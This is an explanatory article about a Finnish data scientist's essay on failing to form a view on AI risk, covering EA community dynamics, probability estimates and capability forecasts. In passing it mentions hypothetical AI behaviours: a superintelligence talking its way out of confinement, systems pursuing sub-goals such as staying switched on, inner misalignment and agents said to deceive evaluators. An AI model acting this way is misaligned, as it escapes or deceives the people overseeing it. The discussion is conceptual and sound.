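# Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen on being a machine learning practitioner undecided about AI safety within effective altruism

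## Who Hyvärinen is and what her 2022 essay says

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen is a Finnish data scientist who volunteers for EA Finland, the national group of the effective altruism movement. In 2022 she posted a long personal essay, *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She describes hearing for several years that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and reading and studying to work out what she thought. Despite her relevant training, she went through the arguments without reaching a coherent opinion, and the essay is about how that can happen. She offers no new argument about AI and refers readers who want one to other sources.

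### Effective altruism and AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many people know it for its advice on giving, and by 2019 Hyvärinen was donating to GiveWell, which looks for charities backed by strong evidence. EA is also a community with local groups, conferences, discussion courses and a careers organisation, 80,000 Hours. It is fairly small, with fewer than 21,000 members in its Facebook group in early 2022 and 2,166 responses to its 2020 survey. Effective Altruism Finland describes itself as a community that asks which of the world's problems are most pressing and how best to solve them. Its events have included talks on catastrophic risks from AI and on AI arms races.

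Part of the movement focuses on existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe, chiefly by pursuing goals that people did not intend. The worry starts from forecasts of AI progress. *AI Safety*, an introduction for the public by Effective Altruism New Zealand, cites projections of substantial progress over the next few decades, possibly to the point where machines outperform people at many or all tasks. It predicts enormous benefits from such machines, and also risks that could be existential.

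AI safety is the research and policy work meant to reduce AI risk. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people actually want from it. The subject gets a lot of attention in EA. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton called 80,000 Hours' profile of existential risks from AI the longest and most in-depth the organization had released. Someone who joins EA for the charity advice will therefore encounter AI risk eventually, and Hyvärinen already had a degree in AI when she joined.

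### Her route into machine learning and into EA

She took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then a master's in computer science, where she chose the algorithms and machine learning track because of the algorithms. Machine learning (ML), which means building programs that learn patterns from data, seemed messy to her. But it had interesting uses, especially in natural language processing, the branch that deals with human language, and that branch became her professional focus. In 2017 she trained her first word embedding model, a simple program that turns words into lists of numbers so that related words end up close together, and was surprised that it worked in Finnish. She writes that AI felt magical to her but was also just programming and statistics.

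In 2018 she finished her master's thesis and took a job as an AI developer at a large consulting company. The same year a friend revived the university's EA club, and she began going to its meetups, partly to keep seeing people from university. By 2021 she was spending hours every week organising EA Finland. In the essay she says she has five years of experience in AI and data science.

That makes her an ML practitioner, someone who builds and deploys ML systems for a living. In her forum comments, collected in *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*, she links her cautious view of AI to this work, which includes estimating whether current technology can solve a given problem under given constraints. In that work it is better to promise too little than too much. She had also had to explain to people why AI can't solve every problem.

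### The course of the essay

Hyvärinen opens her essay with a role-playing game from 2016 in which the players were hackers arguing over whether to release a superintelligent AI, and her character released it. Afterwards the organisers explained that the game drew on a thought experiment about whether a machine smarter than people could talk its way out of any confinement. She thought the answer was too obvious to need an experiment, and was glad that nobody would have to worry about it in real life.

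She had reacted in much the same way as a student. Her professors stressed bias learned from data, military and surveillance uses of AI, and the loss of jobs to automation. Compared with these, the fear of a doomsday machine seemed like something from a film. She was amused by a newspaper interviewee who wanted to keep robot arms away from AIs. An astronomer's estimate that AI had a "0–10%" chance of destroying humanity annoyed her because 0% and 10% are very different numbers.

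In 2019 a philosophy student Hyvärinen knew through EA told her to read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control and pursue its own goals. The student also recommended the papers of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Hyvärinen searched for Christiano and found "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper he co-wrote. She read it as a list of things any ML team already cared about, such as good reward functions and representative data, and assumed that industry would solve them for its own reasons. She borrowed Bostrom's book, found it boring and returned it to the library unfinished. At the next meetup she announced that she would worry about people misusing AI instead. As far as she remembers, nobody questioned this. Looking back, she admits that she did nothing about misuse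 either, and that the danger of misuse was no reason to dismiss the danger Bostrom described.

For the next two years or so, she found reasons why she didn't need an opinion. In 2021, aware that other members of the group were listening when she voiced her hesitation, she decided to read about AI risk until she understood why so many people in EA feared it. She would either be convinced or find the crux, the particular claim on which she and they disagreed.

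This time she finished *Superintelligence*, and told a group chat that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". She thought Bostrom put essentially no limit on what technology can do, and his more technical passages contained variables he never defined. The stranger material put her off most, and left her struggling to take even the sensible parts seriously. One of his proposals, the "Hail Mary" approach, is to give an AI values modelled on those of AIs built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse. By her account, he considers a version that involves simulating all of physics easier to implement. She acknowledged that the book explains well why the first solutions people think of do not work. But she got more out of a single sentence on the website of an AI safety organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about how civilisation's future may depend on code that has to work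 the first time anyone deploys it.

She liked *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, far better. Russell ties the problem to systems that already exist, such as recommendation engines. He does not portray artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, as godlike. He argues that machines with only human ability could still be powerful together because they would share information much faster than people can. He explains what current systems lack and why deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, does not automatically lead to AGI. He proposes that machines learn human values by observing people, but concedes that understanding people is hard for machines. Hyvärinen found the technical parts credible and came to think that AI safety was "not some random nonsense" and that people could approach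 it in meaningful ways. She also thought it would take many jumps in progress before AI safety had any practical bearing on the methods she knew.

Hyvärinen's verdicts on the two books are not unusual. Richard Ngo, who designed the course she took next, replied under the essay that he found neither book very persuasive. He thought Bostrom discusses ML too little to support such large claims, and that Russell spends only a couple of pages on the core of the problem. Ngo estimated that Russell's approach contributes less than 5 per cent of the conceptual work of alignment; another researcher, Rohin Shah, defended the approach. However, Hyvärinen found three people on the course who had an ML background before they came to AI safety, and all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. That is a small sample, but it shows that knowing ML does not by itself put a reader off the book.

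The course was the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme (AGISF), which EA Cambridge ran as a series of readings and group discussions. Hyvärinen had asked for a group with at least one person from industry but did not get one. At first she caught herself sorting the readings into the trivially true and the irrelevant, though she knew she would not learn anything that way. As the weeks passed she talked more, and her friends in Finland became more encouraging about her views. The programme seemed to be working, but after the meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything, because she had been taking part as a version of herself adapted to the group.

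In the rest of the essay, she discusses possible explanations, which she groups under communication, differences in thinking and motivated reasoning (reasoning influenced by what one wants to be true or by what one would lose by accepting a conclusion). She ends with a few things to try, mainly finding someone willing to explain their actual thinking to her and put up with hearing hers.

### What she was undecided about

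Hyvärinen held some quite definite views about AI by 2022, more than the essay's title suggests. She thought alignment was hard. In her experience, it is difficult to get even narrow models, built for a single task, to do what you want. She would probably not board a spaceship steered by an ML system, and steering a spaceship is a much clearer task than carrying out "what humans want".

She also rejected the idea that an intelligent system will automatically have good values. A popular online course from her university teaches that a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips would be clever enough to realise that nobody wanted the planet turned into a paper clip factory. She would not have objected to this earlier, but now she could explain that a system has no reason to acquire human values as it gets very good at optimising for one thing. It might understand what people meant and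 still not have the goal of doing it.

She could not say how important AI risk is. She had no way to rank it against other existential risks, and did not know where the published likelihoods came from. She also did not know why other people were convinced. When she asked friends what they had read beforehand, they usually said they had always known the subject was important. Hyvärinen later explained that these friends had already suspected AI would change a great deal, so they quickly accepted the arguments. She found not understanding them more frustrating than disagreeing with them, because she could not tell whether she disagreed unless she could model what they believed.

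Others found her just as hard to read. At an EA career club in 2022 she asked why people believe it is even possible to build safe AI systems. A friend took her to mean that AI would destroy humanity within a few decades and that nothing could be done, which she did not think at all. The friend's inference needs a premise that she had not granted, namely that somebody will succeed in building very powerful AI. When a reader of the essay summarised her as believing that humans would one day create AGI, Hyvärinen corrected him: she was pessimistic about humans ever creating AGI, and especially about their creating a safe one. Doubt that AGI will arrive lowers the risk, while doubt that it would be safe raises it. Someone who holds both doubts, and holds them partly as gut feelings, has no easy route to a single verdict on how much to worry. (She was writing before the release of ChatGPT in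 November 2022, when it was a good deal easier to doubt that AGI would come.)

In 2019 Hyvärinen gave ignorance as her reason for being undecided, which was true enough then. It no longer explained her position in 2022, when she knew, at least on the surface, most of the topics and arguments that keen members of EA knew. Otto Barten, a commenter who believes in the risk, thought she was better informed than most people in EA who share his belief.

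Disbelief is closer to Hyvärinen's position, but a disbeliever has made up their mind, and she writes that it would be stupid to be convinced that AI can pose no risk. Her position is less distinct from disbelief than she suggests. In the comments she put the chance of AGI within a century very low, and a reader could fairly conclude that she has made up her mind. However, she gave the number reluctantly, and partly so that she could check later whether her view had changed.

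Although undecided, Hyvärinen had spent a great deal of time on the question, and talking about it made her anxious. When a safety researcher suggested that she could leave it unresolved and work on something else, she answered that she was not ready to give up, since AI was her best chance of understanding any existential risk in detail. Until she knew how important AI safety was, she would let herself care only about estimating its importance. She reasoned from her understanding of EA that people who try to do good without knowing what they are doing can cause a lot of damage.

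### Scope, reception and later statements

Hyvärinen had little contact with AI safety professionals and knew the community through her local group, online reading, one virtual conference and AGISF. She mostly uses "AI safety enthusiasts" to mean EA members who think the subject matters a lot and may be considering a career in it. She warns that she translated most of the conversations freely from Finnish, and that the others involved may remember some events differently. The essay is good evidence of how the case for AI safety reached one member of one national group, but weak evidence of how professionals argue among themselves.

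The essay won first place among 53 entries in a writing contest on community building, the work of attracting and supporting members of EA. The organiser had expected 15 to 25 entries. Second place went to an account of a fast-growing student group at Georgia Tech, and third to a report on whether groups should use "EA" in their names. The prize is therefore some evidence that the essay interested people who run groups, but very little evidence that she was right to be unconvinced. The essay drew more than 70 comments. Ngo's was among the kindest. His default guess was that she remained unconvinced largely because she was unusually rigorous. Her own, less flattering explanation was that social and emotional issues were getting in the way. Hers probably deserves more weight, because she knew much more than he did about how her thinking had developed.

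Hyvärinen appears to have made no later public statement of her view, in English or in Finnish. The closest is an undated comment, more recent than her last reply under the essay, in which she says that she has looked in various places and still has "no idea" what the best current AI forecasts are, or the best estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The forum posts listed under her name also cover local groups, Nordic culture and mental health advice, and only the 2022 essay has AI in its title. She calls herself "confused about AI safety" in copies of her forum profile from November 2025 and March 2026, but the line is undated and she may have written it years earlier.

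## The expectation that someone with machine learning skills should have a view

Nobody in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* tells Hyvärinen that she owes anyone an opinion on AI risk. She felt the expectation all the same, and after discussing it with her EA friends she concluded that it was probably her own. Written out as an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. Hyvärinen knows machine learning.
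2. Someone who knows machine learning can judge how serious AI risk is.
3. A committed member of EA who can judge a major cause ought to do so.
4. Other people already treat her opinion as evidence.

Conclusion: she should hold a view.

Hyvärinen knows machine learning, but the rest of the argument that she should have a view on AI safety is more doubtful. For about two years, she relied on what she calls avoidance strategies, which were reasons she gave herself for not having to form an opinion.

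### Her ways out, and what closed them

After giving up on *Superintelligence* in 2019, Hyvärinen told people that she didn't know enough to have an opinion. She assumed that AI safety people knew something from the book that she didn't. She wasn't happy with this answer, because she could have fixed the problem by reading. But it let her keep finding most of EA sensible and AI risk strange without reconciling the two. Looking back, she thinks she pleaded ignorance on purpose.

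That conflicted with how much she values being truthful, so she found another reason: she was not a good fit to work on AI risk, whether or not it was important. The career advice of 80,000 Hours, as she read it, made this easy to believe. But being a poor fit doesn't answer the argument, since a person can recognize that a problem is serious without being able to help solve it, as most people do with cancer.

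Her most interesting way out was to hypothesize that "AI" at work and "AI" in EA writing had a common origin but had drifted so far apart that they now referred to different things. At work, AI was neat but limited. It needed training data, and it needed interfaces to connect it to anything. In EA writing, AI was powerful and dangerous, and the only limit she ever saw anyone discuss was the amount of computation. If she was right, her skills had no bearing on the EA kind, and she could leave it to the people who seemed so confident about what it would do.

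Hyvärinen then saw an advertisement for an ML bootcamp for AI safety enthusiasts. The programme sounded a lot like her daily work, down to learning PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks. Somebody in AI safety evidently thought her kind of AI was relevant, so she concluded that at least the strict version of her hypothesis was wrong. But the advertisement shows only that the organisers thought ML skills were useful for safety research, not that people with those skills can judge how large the danger is.

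Around the same time, she noticed that people near her were forming opinions on AI safety and changing careers because of them. They were not much cleverer or better at mathematics than she was, so she could hardly claim to be unable to do the same.

She then tried turning to other existential risks. Pandemics clearly happen, and she doubted that every laboratory put safety first, so an engineered or escaped disease seemed far more likely to her than an AI catastrophe. But she was not a biologist, and she was alarmed to realise that she found existential risks likely only when she knew nothing about the field. Perhaps some biologists privately doubted the danger from pandemics, just as she did the danger from AI. For a while she even wondered whether everyone who believes in existential risks believes only in the ones they don't understand, an idea she now thinks is clearly wrong. To find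 out, she had to study a risk in a field she knew, which meant returning to AI.

Conversations with other people finally made Hyvärinen feel that she could not stay ignorant about AI risk. In 2021, several acquaintances who had their own doubts about the risk told her that they weren't qualified to judge it. One had started to take it less seriously because Hyvärinen, who knew about AI, didn't seem to think it was important. The same person had noticed that a mutual friend, also knowledgeable about AI, thought it was extremely important. Hyvärinen had been careful not to form an opinion, but people were acting as if she had one. By then she could no longer use inexperience as an excuse, and she did not want to drive anyone away from AI safety if it turned out to matter.

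This is a good reason for her to be careful about what she says, but she has reason to form a view only if her training would make that view a good one.

### How far machine learning knowledge gets her

The best test of that is her exchange with Otto Barten, the commenter who thought her better informed than most believers. In a comment under her essay, he suggested splitting the risk into three probabilities and asked for her estimate of each. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened, so multiplying the three gives the overall risk.

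| | Hyvärinen | Barten |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 100 years | 1% | 50% |
| AGI leads to superintelligence | 99% | 70% |
| Superintelligence destroys humanity | 80% | 40% |
| All three | about 0.8% | 14% |

Barten's total is nearly 18 times hers, entirely because his figure for AGI in the first row is 50 times hers. She is more pessimistic than he is in the other two rows. Once AGI exists, the chance of catastrophe is 79% by her numbers and 28% by his. If she had used his 50% for AGI and kept her other answers, her total would have been about 40%, almost three times his.

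These figures are only a rough guide. Barten said that his were not based on much. Hyvärinen's 99% is for the modest kind of superintelligence that Russell describes, a team of AGIs, and she thought Bostrom's kind much less likely. She also thought that powerful systems without general intelligence could be a serious danger, which the calculation leaves out. Still, the figures show that the disagreement is about whether anyone will build AGI, which looks like the sort of question on which an ML practitioner should have an advantage.

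Barten argued that the missing ingredient was the right algorithms, and that since nobody knows when someone will find them, 99% confidence that thousands of people will fail to find them for a hundred years is too high. Hyvärinen replied that algorithms are not the only limit, and that as a data scientist she is biased towards thinking about training data. Suppose you want to build an automatic doctor. Patients can photograph themselves and take their own temperature. But a doctor also feels whether a joint is moving normally, and nobody records that, whereas online shops collect data on purchases simply by selling things. To collect the joint data, doctors would have to wear gloves that track their hands, and someone would have to store the readings along with each doctor's interpretation.

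Barten answered that people don't learn this way either. They acquire general intelligence first and then pick up a particular skill from a few examples. He said an AGI that needed to know about joints could film and listen to them, or in the worst case send a robot to touch them. He admitted that the AI of the time could not plan this, but he put the chance of such an intelligence within a century at tens of per cent at least.

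She conceded that general intelligence could make up for missing data and that a hundred years is a long time to gather it. She still had the intuition that nobody could develop such an intelligence from a single source of data, such as text, however much of it there was. Barten thought that might well be right. In a later reply she became less sure even of this, because a model trained on text could perhaps learn what its words refer to by interacting with people. She remarked that her opinions kept changing, and she did not offer a new number.

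Barten seems to have had the stronger argument. Hyvärinen's experience gave her real, specific grounds for doubting that AGI could be built with the methods she knew. But to get down to 1% she also needed to rule out methods that other people would invent over the following century, and five years of applied ML are little help with that. She partly recognised this herself, writing in another comment that estimating what you can implement now takes quite a different attitude from working out what future systems might do. She also suspected that she and Barten differed over whether somebody would actually implement the things people can imagine, which depends on people and institutions as much as on ML.

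### The 1% in late 2026

The past four years of progress are strong evidence against her estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months. The November update added much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially.

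In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, someone who doubts the 2027 date can think that 1% by 2122 was far too low.

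Her point about data still partly holds. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. This works well where a computer can check the answer, and much less well where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A task with a checkable answer more or less produces its own training data, which she did not allow for in 2022, but somebody still has to collect the data for a task like feeling a joint. That is a fair reason to expect uneven progress, but no longer much of a reason to expect AGI to take a century.

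Hyvärinen is not unusually bad at this, because people who follow AI for a living get it wrong too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that by 5 March the software engineering forecasts she had made on 14 January already felt much too conservative. Her median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, although the plausible range ran from 5 to 66. Hyvärinen, a consultant who builds language applications in Helsinki, could hardly be expected to see a hundred years ahead when Cotra could not see ten months ahead.

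### What other machine learning people think

ML knowledge doesn't settle the question, since people who have it disagree. Hyvärinen was an outlier among them even when she wrote, and she knew that her 1% estimate was lower than the average among AI researchers. *2022 AI expert survey results*, which covers a poll of ML researchers by the research group AI Impacts, reports an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2059.

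Many experts shared her narrower view that current methods would not lead to AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and only 27% agreed that existing ML paradigms could produce AGI. He set a high bar for AGI, defining it as systems better at STEM research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 3.57 among AI safety researchers and 2.29 among people in industry. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite a survey of 475 members of the main American AI association, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds this view could still expect AGI by 2059 if they expect new methods.

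Field mainly wanted to know whether experts are familiar with the safety arguments, and found that many aren't. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the concept were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

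The evidence for this is thin. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Reading may make people worried, but people who are already worried also read more. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded Field's work, and a small group that is both well-read and very concerned could produce much of the correlation by itself. Field also had respondents read a short passage, in some cases an argument for AI risk, and found no clear effect on their opinions. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted took part. Hyvärinen is one counterexample, since she knew most of the arguments and was still undecided.

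In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers a more open question: what one thing worries you most about AI? Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use, misuse and misinformation, at around a tenth each. Hyvärinen's professors, who warned about surveillance and job losses, fit this pattern. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, however, half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly permanent at 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same AI association, refused to take part in that survey because he thought many of its questions presupposed the doomer's perspective.

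The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a one in twenty chance of disaster and still worry most about fake news, and a question about the single greatest worry leaves out all the others. But it is hard to tell from these answers what an ML practitioner's opinion ought to be. They are also old by the standards of the field, since O'Donovan and colleagues collected theirs more than two years before the latest METR results.

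### Whether she owed anyone an answer

Even if Hyvärinen could judge AI risk fairly well, it wouldn't follow that she had to. Geoffrey Irving, the AGI safety researcher who suggested she work on something else, thought this was true even for an organiser whom others look up to. He said she could tell people that she had thought about it a fair amount without reaching a satisfactory conclusion, and let them decide whether to look into it. He added that she could say a senior AGI safety person had given her permission to have no view. One reader found this cultish and asked why anyone would need permission. Irving replied that he had meant it as a joke to use on people who ask why she isn't deferring to others, and agreed that it read badly.

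Another commenter thought Irving's advice was wrong. They said that many people who know ML stay out of AI safety because they are unconvinced or have never properly wrestled with it, and that Hyvärinen had examined the arguments more rigorously than anyone else they had read. If she kept going, she might find the AI safety community's unstated assumptions or real flaws in the case, and either would be valuable. This is a good reason for her to keep looking, but it doesn't oblige her to reach a conclusion. A careful account of where the arguments fail to convince her would be just as useful without a verdict, and her essay is more or less such an account.

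When a commenter called rachelAF asked Hyvärinen why she wanted a personal view at all, she gave three reasons, only the first of which depends on knowing ML. She hoped, as she had also told Irving, to use her background to understand at least one existential risk. She was also worried by how hard she found the argument to understand, partly because either answer would have downsides for her. And it annoyed her not to know why people in her own movement were convinced. In reply, rachelAF, who has an academic ML background, said the argument is probably hard to understand because there isn't a definitive one, only a collection of fuzzy arguments and intuitions that convince those who already share them. If that is right, more technical knowledge would not have helped Hyvärinen much.

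People who accept the case for AI safety can have just as few reasons of their own. A commenter named Caleb accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* almost immediately, but the more he learned about AI safety, the less he felt he had principled views of his own. He admitted to relying mostly on a weighted average of the opinions of EA people he respected.

Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, describes a similar pressure from inside the field. As he was entering it, people told him to form an inside view, an opinion based on his own understanding of the arguments rather than on trust in others. He thought this meant he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which research was best. This made him so anxious that he almost gave up. Trying the work in three internships helped, as did hearing from an OpenAI researcher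 who had started without clear views and developed them over time. Nanda now thinks that whether AGI is an existential risk is a harder question than most doctoral theses address, and harder still for anyone not working on it full-time. He says that people who mostly do community building don't need an inside view on it.

That describes Hyvärinen's position almost exactly, but Nanda's alternative suits her less well. He already found the basic case for AI safety plausible, so he could defer to people he trusted and get on with the work while his opinions developed. Hyvärinen trusted both her professors, who were not worried about AI risk, and a number of people in EA who were very worried about it. To defer, she would first have had to decide which of them to believe, which would have meant answering most of the original question.

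Nanda's advice is more useful for the acquaintances who were listening to Hyvärinen. He tries to keep the views he reached on his own separate from those he holds after taking other people's opinions into account. Otherwise one person adopts a view from another, a third sees two people who agree, and confidence grows although nobody has learned anything new. Doubt can spread in the same way. Hyvärinen's hesitation rested at that point on a few years of applied machine learning and a library book she hadn't finished, and the acquaintance who became less worried because of her would have done better to ask about her reasons.

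## Why she found doubt hard to voice

Hyvärinen's relief after each AGISF meeting made her suspicious. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, she concludes that she had stopped talking about AI safety as herself, possibly long before the course, and had spoken instead as "me but AI safety compatible".

### The "AI safety compatible" mode

In this mode Hyvärinen comes across as someone who switches quickly between topics, knows the slang and often refers to things she has read. She likes *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. She makes relaxed assumptions about what future AI systems could do, happily compares machine learning with human and animal learning, and doesn't mind people describing software as if it were a person. She sounds confident about building practical ML systems and talks about AI safety as something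 "we" should work on.

Hyvärinen thought she could plausibly have all these traits, and that people in AI safety would like her more if she did. But the mode was already quite far from how she felt. She naturally wants to know how accurate a hypothetical system would have to be and where its data would come from. She is also wary of treating software as a person, partly because she does it so easily. She feels sorry for her Roomba and apologises to her Python scripts, and has to remind herself that they aren't human.

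The mode also made it hard for her to reach her more intuitive views. Because she didn't bring them into the conversation, a good argument changed only the opinions she was presenting. She could therefore talk more every week and sound better informed without getting any closer to a view of her own.

Hyvärinen was hiding something, or she would have had no reason to feel relieved. But she wasn't quite lying, because a liar knows what she thinks, and Hyvärinen had difficulty getting at what she thought. Ordinary politeness does less damage. A guest who keeps quiet about the soup still knows that she dislikes it, and can change her mind if the next spoonful is better. Hyvärinen never got to examine the intuitions behind the opinions she gave in company. Deference would at least have given her an opinion she believed, as it did for Caleb, who deferred to people he respected and really did hold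 the view he ended up with.

She didn't plan to give up the mode altogether. She thought AI safety enthusiasts might not want to talk to her without it, since they would have to deal with her uncertainty all the time. She also learned things from the conversations, even if she struggled to connect them to what she believed.

### Performing scepticism

One reader, who like Hyvärinen had worked professionally with data and ML, wondered whether a more sceptical course would have helped. This reader had facilitated a group in the latest run of AGISF and had encouraged people to question the material, because many of the arguments are speculative or use poorly defined terms. The reader reported that everyone in the group appeared to engage thoughtfully and honestly.

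Hyvärinen replied that everyone she had discussed AI safety with was in favour of critical thinking, including her own facilitator. Part of the problem was time, since five people discussing five texts for an hour and a half get about three minutes each per text. But she thought a bigger problem was what she called performing scepticism. A participant may believe that she is supposed to think critically and independently and then reach roughly the same conclusions as everyone else. She can appear to do this by raising some acceptable objections and keeping her real confusions to herself. To a facilitator who doesn't know her, this looks the same as real doubt.

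If Hyvärinen is right, the facilitator's observation is weak evidence, since people performing scepticism would also have seemed thoughtful and honest. This doesn't show that anyone in the group was performing, and the only case she knew first-hand was her own. The facilitator accepted the distinction and agreed that this was a "terrible terrible failure mode".

Hyvärinen had compared her mode to inner misalignment, the worry that an AI system might behave as its developers want during training while having a different goal. The comparison is partly a joke, and she admits that the technical concept has nothing to do with people putting on a face in company. But the facilitator's difficulty is similar to that of developers who reward behaviour without seeing the goal directly.

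As a first-year mathematics student, Hyvärinen had seen people stay silent for a more innocent reason. Her professor always encouraged questions, but often nobody asked any after he explained a concept. When he checked, the students hadn't grasped it, and they told him they hadn't understood enough to ask a good question. So he announced that "I did not understand anything" counted as a valid question in his lectures. This helped somewhat, although Hyvärinen still often kept quiet. She thinks the same thing happens with AI safety, and that it happened to her when she pleaded ignorance in 2019.

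Those students had an encouraging teacher, so fear of his reaction can't be the whole explanation. They also had their own idea of how good a question had to be. Hyvärinen later saw the problem from the teacher's side when she taught children to program. If a child asked whether a program was good, she would ask what the child thought, and the child usually took this for a trick question. Inviting people to think for themselves apparently isn't enough if they believe you are holding back the right answer.

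Hyvärinen says she probably didn't mention most of the essay's points during the course sessions, though at least one was worth mentioning. The curriculum described an agent as learning to "deceive" its human evaluators, but Hyvärinen thought the evaluators were just bad at labelling images. She thought the wording mattered because people in AI safety also worry about systems that deceive on purpose. After reading the essay, Ngo rewrote the passage and added that agents of the time probably couldn't deceive deliberately.

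### What each answer would have cost her

Hyvärinen expected people to suspect her of motivated reasoning. She agreed that it was an issue, but thought her motives might push her toward believing in AI risk rather than away from it. She didn't want humanity to be in danger, but AI risk would have been a very convenient cause to believe in for someone who wants to improve the world. It was hugely important if real, and few people outside the community appreciated it. Reasonable projects could get funding. People she admired worked on it, including a friend who moved into AI governance research while she was writing the essay. The field was also short of people with relevant experience, which she had.

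Being convinced would have had drawbacks too. She would have had to conclude that almost everyone who had taught her about AI or worked with her on it was wrong, and most of her friends outside EA would probably not have taken her seriously. She would have tried to change jobs or, failing that, moved her volunteering to AI safety. She thought she could accept all this. If a button could have convinced her on a deep, rational level, she thought she would have been better off pressing it.

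She was more afraid of concluding that AI risk was not a priority. That would mean EA had made a great error that was growing every year, so something had to be wrong with how the movement made decisions. She would have had to ask what else it had got wrong. Whenever she met someone from EA, she would have had to choose between being honest about AI safety and keeping their cooperation. She thought she might then leave the movement, even though she liked it and it was helping her do good. She had no hope of correcting it from inside, because she saw herself as a random person nobody had reason to listen to.

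These motives pushed her towards both answers, so they explain her indecision better than they show which answer she would have favoured. As long as she was undecided, she didn't have to tell her professors or her friends that they were wrong. Her own summary is similar, in that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, so she didn't really want to make up her mind.

She probably exaggerated what was at stake for EA. A movement can reasonably work to prevent an unlikely disaster. With eight billion people alive, even the 0.8% chance implied by her later answers to Barten means more than 60 million expected deaths. Someone who accepted that estimate could think EA had badly overestimated the risk and still be glad that some people were working on it. She would then be arguing with her friends about how much money and attention the problem deserves, which is much less frightening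 than arguing about whether EA works at all.

### What her friends said

To test one of her fears, Hyvärinen asked her EA friends whether they would still be her friends if she stopped investigating and, by default, treated AI safety as unimportant. Over a few hours of conversation, they told her that they would, and that they would still want her in EA and in the group, at least unless she started actively working against AI safety. They wouldn't even have been very surprised, because they felt that a lot of people had fuzzy opinions. The conversation led her to think that the expectation was her own.

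Publishing the essay also scared Hyvärinen. She imagined that readers would think she wasn't EA-like, or get angry that she disliked *Superintelligence*. She worried that if she later wanted to work on AI safety, perhaps nobody would cooperate with her because she had voiced doubts. Instead she won a prize, and one commenter was certain that EA would welcome her whatever she thought of AI risk. She replied that she felt welcome enough to post such a story but also felt pressure to conform.

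Her friends' answer is good evidence against the idea that the group simply punishes doubters. But they could speak only for themselves, and only about friendship, so they couldn't promise that a stranger at a conference would take her seriously. They also made an exception for active opposition, although Hyvärinen had no wish to campaign against anyone.

Tolerance could also leave Hyvärinen's doubts unanswered, since she could keep her friends without ever learning why they believed what they did. When she had already read a text that someone recommended, that person would sometimes give up and say that people were allowed to have different views. She would have preferred to hear why the text had convinced them. Another commenter missed the earlier days of EA, when people argued more aggressively about which causes mattered, and thought the movement had become more "live and let live".

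She hardly ever felt that AI safety enthusiasts treated her concerns as valid information. They seemed to be estimating whether it was worth trying to persuade her, though she adds that this last impression is probably false in most cases. She avoided questioning AI safety too much in case it insulted them. She also suspected that some of them were holding back, perhaps because they were afraid of putting her off with a badly chosen argument, or of showing uncertainty when it was already so hard to convince anyone. If so, both sides were hiding doubts that would have made the conversation useful.

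### Whether other sceptics report the same

Some commenters recognised themselves in the essay. One had been around EA for a long time without forming strong views on AI safety. Another, who had studied psychology, had gone months without seriously thinking about it because they assumed they couldn't contribute. This isn't surprising, since they had chosen to comment on an essay about this problem.

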